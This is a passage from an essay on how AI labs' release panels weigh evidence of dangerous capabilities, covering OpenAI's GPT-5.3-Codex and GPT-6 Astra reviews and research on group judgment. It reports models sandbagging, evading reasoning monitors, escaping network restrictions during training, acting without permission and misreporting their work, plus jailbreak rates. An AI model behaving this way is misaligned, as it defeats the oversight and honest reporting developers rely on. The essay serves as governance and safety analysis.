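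OpenAI answered that the safeguards were not yet required. The framework lists risks and safeguards in adjacent columns of a table. The risk column describes a model that could get past OpenAI's monitoring as a danger "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. The safeguards column does not include this condition. In a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and that it had always meant the condition to apply to both. It told Nolan that, based on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including SAG, the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy.

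Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and found no ambiguity. OpenAI's reading seems possible to me, since it is natural to read a safeguard as a response to the risk listed beside it. But the company published this reading on the day of the launch that depended on it, and a developer that interprets its rule only when the rule becomes a burden will not get much benefit of the doubt. The Midas Project's strongest argument is that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before releasing the model.

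OpenAI's factual claim was also shaky, because OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, but the model solved none of the challenges in a multi-stage attack test run by Irregular, an outside security company. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

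Everyone agreed that the framework covered GPT-5.3-Codex but disagreed about which safeguards it therefore required, so SAG's authority to make the final decision on coverage did little to settle the dispute. Now that SB 53 is in force, the panel's reading is not necessarily final anyway, because the attorney general can bring a case based on a different one.

### GPT-5.4 Pro

A month later OpenAI released two versions of GPT-5.4, Thinking and Pro. It charged much more for Pro, which it intended for people who wanted maximum performance on complex tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers only Thinking by name. Mahajan and a co-author (2026) objected in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* that Pro, the stronger version, had no published safety tests. They had come across the problem after accidentally spending $6,000 running a biology benchmark on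 the previous Pro version, which did surprisingly well.

They later added a correction, saying that Pro is probably the same model with extra software that runs many attempts at once and picks the best. OpenAI had handled Pro versions this way since o3-pro in 2025, when it referred users to the card for the ordinary o3. Its GPT-5 card likewise described Pro as the Thinking model using parallel computing. On this view, there was no new model to review. Mahajan and the co-author replied that the risk comes from the whole system, and that OpenAI prices and lists Pro as a separate product.

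The framework partly supports both sides. OpenAI is supposed to test models at their highest settings and with the best available supporting software, so a proper review of Thinking should already cover what Pro can do. But the GPT-5.4 card mentions only that testers tried a variety of methods and does not specify whether Pro's was among them. For GPT-5, OpenAI tested the Pro version's biology skills separately, because parallel computing could raise scores and the model was already near the High threshold.

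The practical stakes were modest. OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in both biology and cybersecurity, so Pro presumably came with the same safeguards, and even its critics thought catastrophic misuse highly unlikely. The remaining doubt concerns AI self-improvement. OpenAI found that Thinking had no plausible chance of reaching the High threshold in that category, but it published no separate finding for Pro. It could have settled the question with one sentence in the card. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it issued a new card even though the models kept their names, which suggests it can cover variants without much trouble.

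### Sorting hundreds of cases, or millions

Microsoft instead decides what to review based on how customers will use a system, not how capable it is. Since 2019 its staff have had to report any proposed use of AI that could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The Office of Responsible AI sorts these reports under the Sensitive Uses programme. It advises on simpler cases directly and takes harder ones to a panel of experts from around the company. The panel can add requirements or recommend against the work.

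Microsoft's first Responsible AI Transparency Report, published in May 2024, counted more than 900 submissions since 2019, including 300 in 2023. Nearly 70 percent of the 2023 cases involved generative AI, as did 77 percent of the 2024 cases that received hands-on advice, according to the next year's report. Three hundred cases a year is about six a week, too many for senior experts to debate each one, so the person who sorts the cases ends up deciding most of them. The published totals don't show how many cases staff should have submitted but didn't. To estimate that number, Microsoft would have to audit a random sample of projects that nobody reported.

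Refusal cases are far more numerous, so software has to sort them. For GPT-5.3-Codex, a fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity and passed them to a second model, which judged how risky they were. Human reviewers saw only some of the most serious cases. On a test set that OpenAI made deliberately difficult, the second model caught 78 percent of the risky prompts, and only 37 percent of the prompts it flagged were risky. A refusal panel that draws its examples from this queue will see many false alarms and none of the dangerous requests that the software missed, so it may well conclude that the rule is too strict. The panel should also review a sample of unflagged conversations.

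### One model, three questions

Once a case arrives, someone has to write down what the panel is deciding. GPT-5.3-Codex is a good example of how much the wording matters. The issue was whether the model needed the safeguards for High cyber ability, and OpenAI published enough test results to answer several versions of that question.

If the panel had asked, "Is there proof of danger?", the answer would have been no, because OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold. The model could then have been released without the extra safeguards.

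OpenAI asked whether it could rule out the danger. The model had exceeded the company's warning levels on all three of its cyber benchmarks and had succeeded in 80 percent of simulated network attack scenarios, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI could not rule out the danger, so it applied the safeguards.

A third version of the question is "Is this safer than what is already available?" The answer depends on which test the panel sees. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86 percent of the network attack challenges, while GPT-5.2 Thinking, an earlier model, solved all of them. The older model was also better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and the two tied at evading defences. A panel with only these results might reasonably decide that the new model added no danger. But GPT-5.2 Thinking scored only 47 percent in OpenAI's own simulated attacks,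 and a panel with those results would decide that the new model did add danger.

Comparison also lets standards drift. When SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, so a careless rival can make a release look more acceptable. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI's clause on rivals could apply even to a critical-risk model, although the company had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". US regulators have had a related problem with medical devices, many of which reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an older device. Each device can differ only slightly from the one before it, but the last can still differ a lot from the first.

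Wording affects decisions. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72 percent of participants chose a programme that would certainly save 200 of 600 people, but only 22 percent chose the same programme when it was described as one in which 400 would die. The three questions about GPT-5.3-Codex differ in meaning as well as wording, because each puts the burden of proof in a different place, so a panel can change its answer between them without being irrational. How much proof should be enough is a separate question, and the panel can't decide it sensibly if the wording has already fixed the answer.

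OpenAI used two of these questions in the same review. For cyber ability, it treated "cannot rule out" as a yes. For long-range autonomy, it wrote that it did "not yet have evidence" of the ability and treated this as a no. The second choice decided the dispute with the Midas Project. If OpenAI had asked whether it could rule out long-range autonomy, it would have struggled to do so without a robust test, and even its own reading of the rule would have required the missing safeguards.

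### Signs of bad intake

One warning sign is a case that arrives in pieces, each too small to trigger a review. If a company improves a model by 5 percent ten times, the total gain is about 63 percent, yet no single update looks significant. Anthropic's 2024 rule guarded against this by comparing each model with the last one that had been fully assessed, not with the version just before it. Changes to deployment can also add up, for example when a company adds web access, then permission to run code, then longer sessions. Users can get around refusal rules in a similar way, by splitting a harmful project into innocent-looking requests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex described this risk as under-studied.

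Another sign is a launch date set before the review. In 2024, testers squeezed the evaluations of GPT-4o into a week despite complaints from employees, according to a press report that the Sun Journal reprinted. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. Many of the employees who objected expected the model to pass, and they may have been right. But a panel that finds something odd a week before launch has to either ignore it or embarrass the company, whereas two months earlier it could have asked for another test.

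The last sign is a question with only one possible answer. "Which safeguards should we add before Thursday's launch?" sounds demanding but assumes that the launch will go ahead. SAG's standard options also lean this way. If SAG finds the safeguards insufficient, OpenAI expects it to propose conditions that would make them sufficient. The options don't include "Do not release this model", although SAG could presumably reach that outcome by finding that no conditions would be enough. For GPT-5.3-Codex, a better question would have been whether to offer its cyber abilities to every logged-in user, only to security professionals with verified identities, or to nobody until OpenAI had a proper test of long-range autonomy.

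## Weighing evidence about a dangerous capability

Once a panel has agreed on its question, it has to judge how dangerous the model is, mostly from reports by the company's own staff.

### What the panel reads

OpenAI's Capabilities Report starts with automated tests that staff run on every covered model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that staff choose in advance as a sign that a model may have become dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a typical test of 322 questions about virology experiments. OpenAI set the threshold at 31 percent, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 56 percent.

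A score above the threshold is not conclusive, because SAG also considers how sound the test is and can order what OpenAI calls a deep dive. Specialists may probe the model by hand, outside evaluators may run their own tests, or researchers may measure whether the model helps novices do better in a laboratory.

The Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, matches each to a safeguard and gives evidence that the safeguard works. If the threat is a malicious user, staff may claim that the model will refuse, that monitors will catch the user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. If the threat is the model acting harmfully by itself, they may claim that it lacks the ability, that it reliably follows human intentions, or that something will stop it.

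When staff connect such claims into a single argument, they have a safety case. The method is older than AI. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require a written safety case for each offshore installation, which put the burden of proving safety on the operator. Anthropic recommends that the whole AI industry meet a similar standard, which it calls a "strong argument". A developer whose models might sabotage its work could at first argue that they aren't capable enough to do so. As the models improve, the argument has to rest on restrictions, monitoring and evidence about how they tend to behave. Once models do much of the research behind the argument, Anthropic wants developers to consider whether a model has manipulated the evidence.

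A safety case can also reassure people who should be worried. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. A panel can guard against this by asking the people who wrote a safety case which test result would have made them withdraw it. If they can't name one, the tests probably had little influence on their conclusion.

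The panel also needs to know how strong the case must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected that the framework's sections on safeguards generally did not specify a level of assurance. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" could mean that safeguards fail once in a hundred serious attempts or once in a million.

### Why a test can miss an ability

A model that breaks into a system clearly has the ability to do so, but a failed attempt shows only that the model did not succeed under those conditions. OpenAI therefore treats test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may later find better prompts, tools or ways of retraining it.

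Safety training can hide an ability from testers, because a model that declines to answer a question gets no marks for it even if it knows the answer. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63 percent, below the threshold of 80 percent. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 90 percent. The model's real knowledge probably lies somewhere in between, but a panel with only the lower score would have seen no reason for concern. For the most dangerous biological abilities, OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses.

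A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI had Astra do this as an experiment and concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. Under the 2025 framework, staff should respond to sandbagging by finding a test method that overcomes it or by assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's capability, but both are difficult if nobody has noticed the sandbagging.

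Some tests measure only a stand-in for the ability that matters. OpenAI tests for the Critical level in biology with tasks that are safer than designing a new pathogen, such as predicting how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve. Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests, and OpenAI concluded that it had not reached Critical in biology. But OpenAI set the thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that setting them was difficult. The panel should give these results less weight than a test in which the model either takes control of a computer or doesn't.

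Tests can also overstate a capability. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known security flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw it recalled. OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about old flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws published more recently. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

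### How much doubt is enough

A panel can make two mistakes. It can hold back a model that is safe, at a cost of C_hold, or release one that has the dangerous ability, at a cost of C_release. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. A hold is a mistake only if the model is safe, so on average it costs (1 − p) × C_hold. A release is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so on average it costs p × C_release. The panel should hold when a release would cost more, which happens when

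p > C_hold / (C_hold + C_release)

Suppose that a wrongful hold does 1 unit of harm and a wrongful release does 19. The cut-off is 1 / (1 + 19), so the panel should hold the model whenever the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 5 percent. At 10 percent, the expected harm is 1.9 units from releasing and 0.9 from holding, so the panel should hold the model even though it is probably safe. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the cut-off would be 50 percent.

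A clean test result may not bring the probability below the cut-off. Suppose the panel starts with a 30 percent chance that the model has the ability. Its test detects the ability in 80 percent of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 8 percent, so a panel with a 5 percent cut-off should still hold. The chance would fall below 5 percent only if the test detected the ability in about 88 percent or more of the models that have it.

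Panels can rarely fill in these numbers. Companies have released too few models at this level to calculate p from past cases. C_release is even harder to estimate, since a model with a dangerous ability may never cause a disaster. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a wrongful release has a 1 in 10 chance of causing $200 billion in damage, its expected cost is $20 billion, but if the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected cost is $200 million. If a wrongful hold costs $1 billion, the cut-off is about 5 percent in the first case and 83 percent in the second. Honest experts could easily disagree by that much.

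C_hold includes more than the company's lost sales. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the limits would also stop some legitimate work on fixing security flaws. The company bears much of the loss from a hold, while people outside it bear most of the loss from a disaster. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore set the cut-off too high, even if it estimates every probability correctly.

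A panel without good numbers can still use the rule to check its verdict. If it releases a model that it thinks has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, it is treating a wrongful release as at most four times as bad as a wrongful hold. Members who think a wrongful release is much worse than that should vote to hold.

The rule also limits the panel to a full release or none. In practice, the panel can restrict access, add safeguards or wait for another test. If a safeguard with few drawbacks would remove most of the danger, the panel can require it at a much lower probability of danger than would justify holding the model back.

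### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Under its framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert judgment.

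OpenAI acted without waiting for proof. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, including in training. Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that, according to a White House official, the company had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release. OpenAI had already paused some training after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety. On August 28 it restarted a large paused training run but kept some smaller experimental ones on hold.

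On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The strongest evidence came from two attempts to break into widely used, well-protected software. Staff gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, let it run up to 64 assistant agents, and offered no ideas of their own. It took control of an operating system within 12 hours. It had a working attack on a browser after 29 hours. Experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, so they had Astra try the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. If the testers had stopped after one day, they would have recorded the browser attack as a failure.

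Irregular, the outside security company, got less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found a severe flaw in a widely used cloud database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The two sets of results are compatible because Irregular tested the model without access to the public internet, while OpenAI's experts gave it web access and a lot of computing effort. Two successes are also better evidence that the model has an ability than several failures are that it lacks one. The word "many" in the threshold is a bigger problem, because OpenAI described successful attacks on only one browser and one operating system. A panel that wanted to delay the Critical label could have argued that two targets were not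 many. OpenAI applied the label despite this doubt, which makes the finding more credible because the label brought extra work and delay. However, the label also advertised how powerful the model was, so it was not purely a burden.

On September 3, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme, which gives approved defenders access to cyber tools. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and developers would get it "in the coming days". OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and vetted defenders were to get access next.

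The process took 27 days, only two of them after OpenAI confirmed the Critical level. OpenAI had been strengthening the safeguards since August 7 in case Astra was Critical, so this timing is less reckless than it sounds. By September the main question was whether those safeguards were good enough.

### The safeguards behind the release

OpenAI protects against malicious users largely by applying stricter safeguards to anyone who isn't an approved defender. Defenders use demonstration attacks to confirm that a flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to build one with the ordinary safeguards and 92 percent with the settings for approved defenders. The public release is therefore much less dangerous than the underlying model, as long as attackers can't get approved access or jailbreak the model.

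Astra refused 91.5 percent of jailbreaks, which are harmful requests designed to trick a model into complying, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. The 8.5 percent that Astra did not refuse would be a serious problem if refusals were the only defence. Someone who tried twenty times would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent, though real attempts are not. OpenAI also uses filters that check the conversation and restricts suspicious accounts. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own search found new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, and the company then added protections against them.

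The safeguards also have to cover a model that attacks something without being told to. OpenAI built decoy systems that a model might break into instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. On September 9, after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Even if a model passes all of 100 independent tests, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 percent. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that others rely on.

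Monitoring is supposed to catch what training misses. Astra's monitor checks the model's actions and chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out while working) and can stop a conversation when it detects serious misbehaviour. It can't automatically pause some requests from developers' software, and OpenAI acknowledged that harm could occur before the monitor intervenes.

OpenAI also admitted that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, because Astra writes shorter chains of thought and more often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. The UK institute tested Astra on mathematics problems without letting it write out any reasoning. It estimated Astra's time horizon, measured by how long such problems take people, at 31 minutes, compared with under four for Sol, but cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. When OpenAI told Astra to misbehave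 secretly, it sometimes evaded monitors that read only its reasoning, while monitors that also saw its actions caught much more.

OpenAI's evidence that Astra was better aligned included a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But a model that reveals less about its reasoning may draw fewer flags for that reason alone. Training and monitoring are therefore not fully independent layers of protection, and a panel that treated them as independent would underestimate the remaining risk.

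Some staff said publicly that they were worried, and *Astra is hard to monitor* collects several of their statements. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI when Astra launched, called the model more aligned than earlier ones but less monitorable, "a concerning trend that we take very seriously". Korbak attributed the drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence. Marcus Williams wrote that Astra could sandbag without detection and sometimes seemed to do so. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing". TNW (2026) reported that Pachocki also wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". In these statements, none of them called for OpenAI to withdraw the model.

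OpenAI promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to show that a model is aligned. It left the details for later, and the limit can't constrain a panel until someone defines it. The company also reported that its internal Safeguards Report informed SAG's recommendation and leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. It published a summary of the report, so outsiders can examine the evidence but can't see how SAG weighed the loss of monitorability against the other evidence.

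### Opus 4, Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra

Anthropic faced a similar doubt in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In one trial, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic released Opus 4 on schedule, but with stricter security and with filters aimed at a narrow set of questions about weapons. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, did not get the stricter protections.

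Anthropic could act on weak evidence because it had prepared the safeguards in advance. If it was wrong about Opus 4, the safeguards wasted some computing power and blocked some questions from honest biologists. Astra needed weeks of additional work, and OpenAI delayed parts of its development to do it. Preparing safeguards before a model needs them is probably the easiest way to make caution practical.

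In 2026, Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos publicly and offered it only to approved organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. In June it released a safer version, and Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". Limited access lets defenders start fixing flaws before attackers have the same tool, and gives the company time to learn how people use it. It also lets the company choose who benefits. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) acknowledged that withholding Mythos was widely seen as responsible, but objected that the public was relying on the discretion of a few executives, an objection that would apply even if those executives had chosen well.

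In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because of how the model behaved in tests. The model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission and failed to report accurately what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that it was more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on communicating with users, although it was less prone to giving up.

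This was an easier decision than the one on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had observed the failures directly, so it did not need to decide how much doubt to tolerate. The hold also did little harm to customers, who could already use GPT-6 Astra and missed only the newer version's improvements. A company with no comparable product on sale would have been under much more pressure to release the new model.

But holding back a public release does little to reduce risks inside the company. ITPro noted that most of OpenAI's incidents came from its own testing, and that the company had not said clearly whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally. On September 20, a different OpenAI model got around network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours.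 If this was the most serious kind of alert, the people responding to it were much slower than OpenAI assumes in its 30-minute rule.

### When others already offer the ability

A company may accept that its model is dangerous and still argue that releasing it would change little, because people can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis and defines it as arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose.

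The argument that a release adds little risk because the capability is already available is sometimes correct. If an attacker can already use a rival's model that has no safeguards, a second model of the same strength adds little. But the panel has to compare what an attacker can get from each model. If the rival's equally capable model has strong filters and the company releases its own without them, the attacker gains a great deal.

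Both companies' rules try to separate good uses of the argument from bad ones. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only after confirming that a rival has developed or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and only under the conditions described earlier. Anthropic's rule has no such trigger. When the company judges that the industry's overall risk is high and relies partly on this argument, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, state the benefits of continuing, and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. Relying heavily on the argument also requires Board and LTBT approval. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, which makes it harder to present a dangerous model as safe merely because other models are no safer.

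Anthropic also limits the argument when it is ahead of its rivals. If it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it commits to requiring a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and to delaying development as needed. This seems right, since a leader can't blame its rivals for a danger that only it can create. But companies seldom know what their rivals are about to release, and Anthropic concedes that it will often be unable to tell whether the commitment applies.

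The most serious objection is that every developer can make the same argument. Suppose five companies each have an unreleased model that would add 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster. Each expects the other four to release, compares a risk of 8 percent with one of 10, and concludes that its own contribution is small. All five release, and the risk rises from zero to 10 percent. OpenAI's clause makes this outcome less likely because a company must confirm that a rival has developed or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. But an unreleased model can count, so a company could still release first. The clause does even less to prevent a gradual decline. Once one careless company has released a model, each of the others may relax its safeguards until they are only slightly better than that company's, while still accurately claiming to be more careful than someone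 else.

A release can also change what other developers do, and a comparison of existing models misses this effect. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) described concern about a design, reportedly used in OpenAI's Astra, that lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the design and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard for keeping models' reasoning readable. A panel that takes this concern seriously should include the models a release may encourage when it estimates the marginal risk.

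## Turning separate opinions into one verdict

Panel members can read the same reports and still disagree about how dangerous a model is, but the company needs one answer from them. Research on group judgment mostly supports having members write down their own judgments, discuss them, revise them in private, and then combine them under a rule set beforehand. OpenAI's published rules for SAG leave the procedure to the panel, except that the chair makes any final decision.

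### Writing before talking

In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in a year. When students could see one another's estimates, the estimates moved closer together and the students grew more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. A panel runs the same risk if its chair speaks first. If four members then agree with the chair, the company may count five independent opinions when the members have only followed the chair.

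Private written judgments are easy to collect, and they are most useful when they include a probability. If the panel's cut-off for holding a model is a 5 percent chance that it is dangerous, a member who estimates 6 percent and a member who estimates 60 percent will both vote to hold. One more clean test might change the first member's vote but probably not the second's, and the panel would not see this difference from a show of hands. Members should also list the facts behind their estimates, especially any their colleagues may not have seen.

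### Facts that only one member knows

The main reason to hold a discussion is that each member knows something the others don't. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus tested whether groups use this kind of knowledge by asking groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member read all the information, 83 percent of groups chose the candidate with the most good points. In other groups, each member read a selection that made this candidate look worse than a rival, although the four members together had all the information. Only 18 percent of those groups chose the best candidate.

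Stasser and Titus explained much of this with arithmetic. If each member has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to one member comes up 30 percent of the time. A fact known to all four comes up unless all four fail to mention it, which gives 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. The group therefore spends most of its time on what everyone knew before the meeting.

Later experiments support the finding. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies covering more than 3,000 groups, and found that groups with scattered information were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information. Most of these groups were strangers discussing invented cases, but hospital teams behave similarly. In 1996 James Larson and colleagues studied 24 teams, each made up of two doctors and a medical student, and showed each member a different version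 of a patient interview. The teams were more likely to discuss symptoms that all three members had seen than symptoms only one had seen.

Members of a release panel are likely to know different things because they come from different departments. When OpenAI reviewed GPT-6 Astra, one member might have known that the monitor couldn't automatically pause some developers' requests, and another that the model was writing down less of its reasoning. Either fact might seem tolerable alone. A panel that heard both would have more reason to worry, because the monitor, the last safeguard, would have less reasoning to check and couldn't always pause a request.

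Stasser and colleagues found in 1995 that groups discussed more of the facts that only some members had when everyone knew who was the expert on what. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2006 that groups whose members disagreed at the start found the best option more often, even when nobody had favoured it. So before anyone argues for a verdict, the chair could announce each member's field and ask everyone for a fact that the others probably lack. A chair who has read the private judgments can also see which facts appear in only one of them.

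### When talk makes people more extreme

Discussion also tends to push a group further in the direction it already leaned, an effect psychologists call group polarization. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found that French students who liked President de Gaulle and disliked Americans felt more strongly about both after discussing them. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions in groups with others from their own city. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, and opinions within each group became more alike.

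A panel can be right to end a meeting more worried than any of its members were beforehand. Suppose five reviewers each start at even odds, and each finds separate evidence that raises the probability of danger to 60 percent. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5, so together the five pieces raise them to about 7.6 to 1, or 88 percent. But if all five reviewers reached 60 percent by reading the same report, the panel has only one piece of evidence and should stay at 60. Before accepting a shift, a panel needs to know how much of their evidence the members share.

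People also shift their views because they want their group's approval. Daniel Isenberg reviewed the research in 1986 and concluded that both arguments and social comparison play a part, and that arguments usually have the larger effect. But if most members already favour release, they will probably offer more arguments for it, so even an open-minded member will hear mostly one side.

### Agreement inside the panel and outside it

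When a panel ends its meeting in agreement, its members may have found the right answer or simply settled on a common view. To separate the two possibilities, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues formed four mock panels of experienced US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reviewers for a 2017 paper and had them score applications from the same pool of 25 real grant proposals. After discussion, reviewers within a panel agreed more, but the panels agreed less with one another.

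Recordings of the meetings suggest why. Reviewers commented on whether a colleague's score matched their criticisms, and on what a given number ought to mean. The paper's title quotes one such remark, "Your comments are meaner than your score". Each panel therefore settled on its own idea of a good score, and nothing aligned those ideas across panels.

In 2018 the same team examined the scores and critiques that 43 reviewers had written for these 25 proposals before any discussion. They found no agreement. On average, two scores for the same proposal were no closer than two scores for different proposals. However, NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the reviewers were comparing only good proposals. A panel comparing a safe model with an obviously dangerous one should agree more.

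Results from real funders are mixed. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of a large European grant scheme, found high agreement among reviewers both before and after they met. But it cited earlier research in which panel discussion reduced disagreement without making the final score more reliable. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites much lower agreement at the US National Science Foundation, between 0.18 and 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, examined 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found that most factors, including reviewers' experience and expertise, had at most small effects on disagreement.

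*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 percent of the top-scoring ones. Recognising a bad proposal seems easier than picking the best of several good ones. If the same holds for AI models, a release panel can put more trust in its agreement that a model is unfit than in its agreement that a model is good enough.

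AI safety researchers judging work in their own field also disagree a great deal. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten of them to score 135 short research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in two separate pairs and revised their scores. The two pairs' preferences matched 53 percent of the time before discussion, about the rate expected by chance, and 49 percent afterwards.

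Discussion did help when researchers reported strong confidence in their judgments. Among those judgments, agreement rose from 59 to 68 percent. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57 percent, so discussion seems to have added something that averaging could not. But the 68 percent comes from only about 60 comparisons, and some researchers may have become confident because their proposals were easy to judge.

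Baig and colleagues used an AI model to help sort the 129 disagreements in the recordings by cause. In about a third, one of the two researchers had misread the proposal or didn't know about earlier research, or both had found the proposal confusing. A conversation can fix these problems in minutes. In another 44 percent, the researchers expected different results from an experiment or gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. Talking can clarify these disagreements, but pressure to resolve them may only lead one researcher to keep quiet.

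### Delphi and IDEA

The Delphi method is meant to keep the benefits of discussion without the pressure to conform. Members answer anonymously, a facilitator circulates the answers and the reasons for them, and members answer again, usually several times. In 1963, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation described an early trial in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by three quarters. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after five rounds the range was 167 to 360.

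Nobody could check whether the later answers were better, and members may also move towards the middle because they dislike standing out. Experiments that use questions with known answers give better evidence, and Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed these in 1999. Delphi was more accurate than averaging members' first answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. It did better than ordinary meetings in five studies, worse in one and about the same in two. Many participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, so the results may not carry over fully to experts judging a new model.

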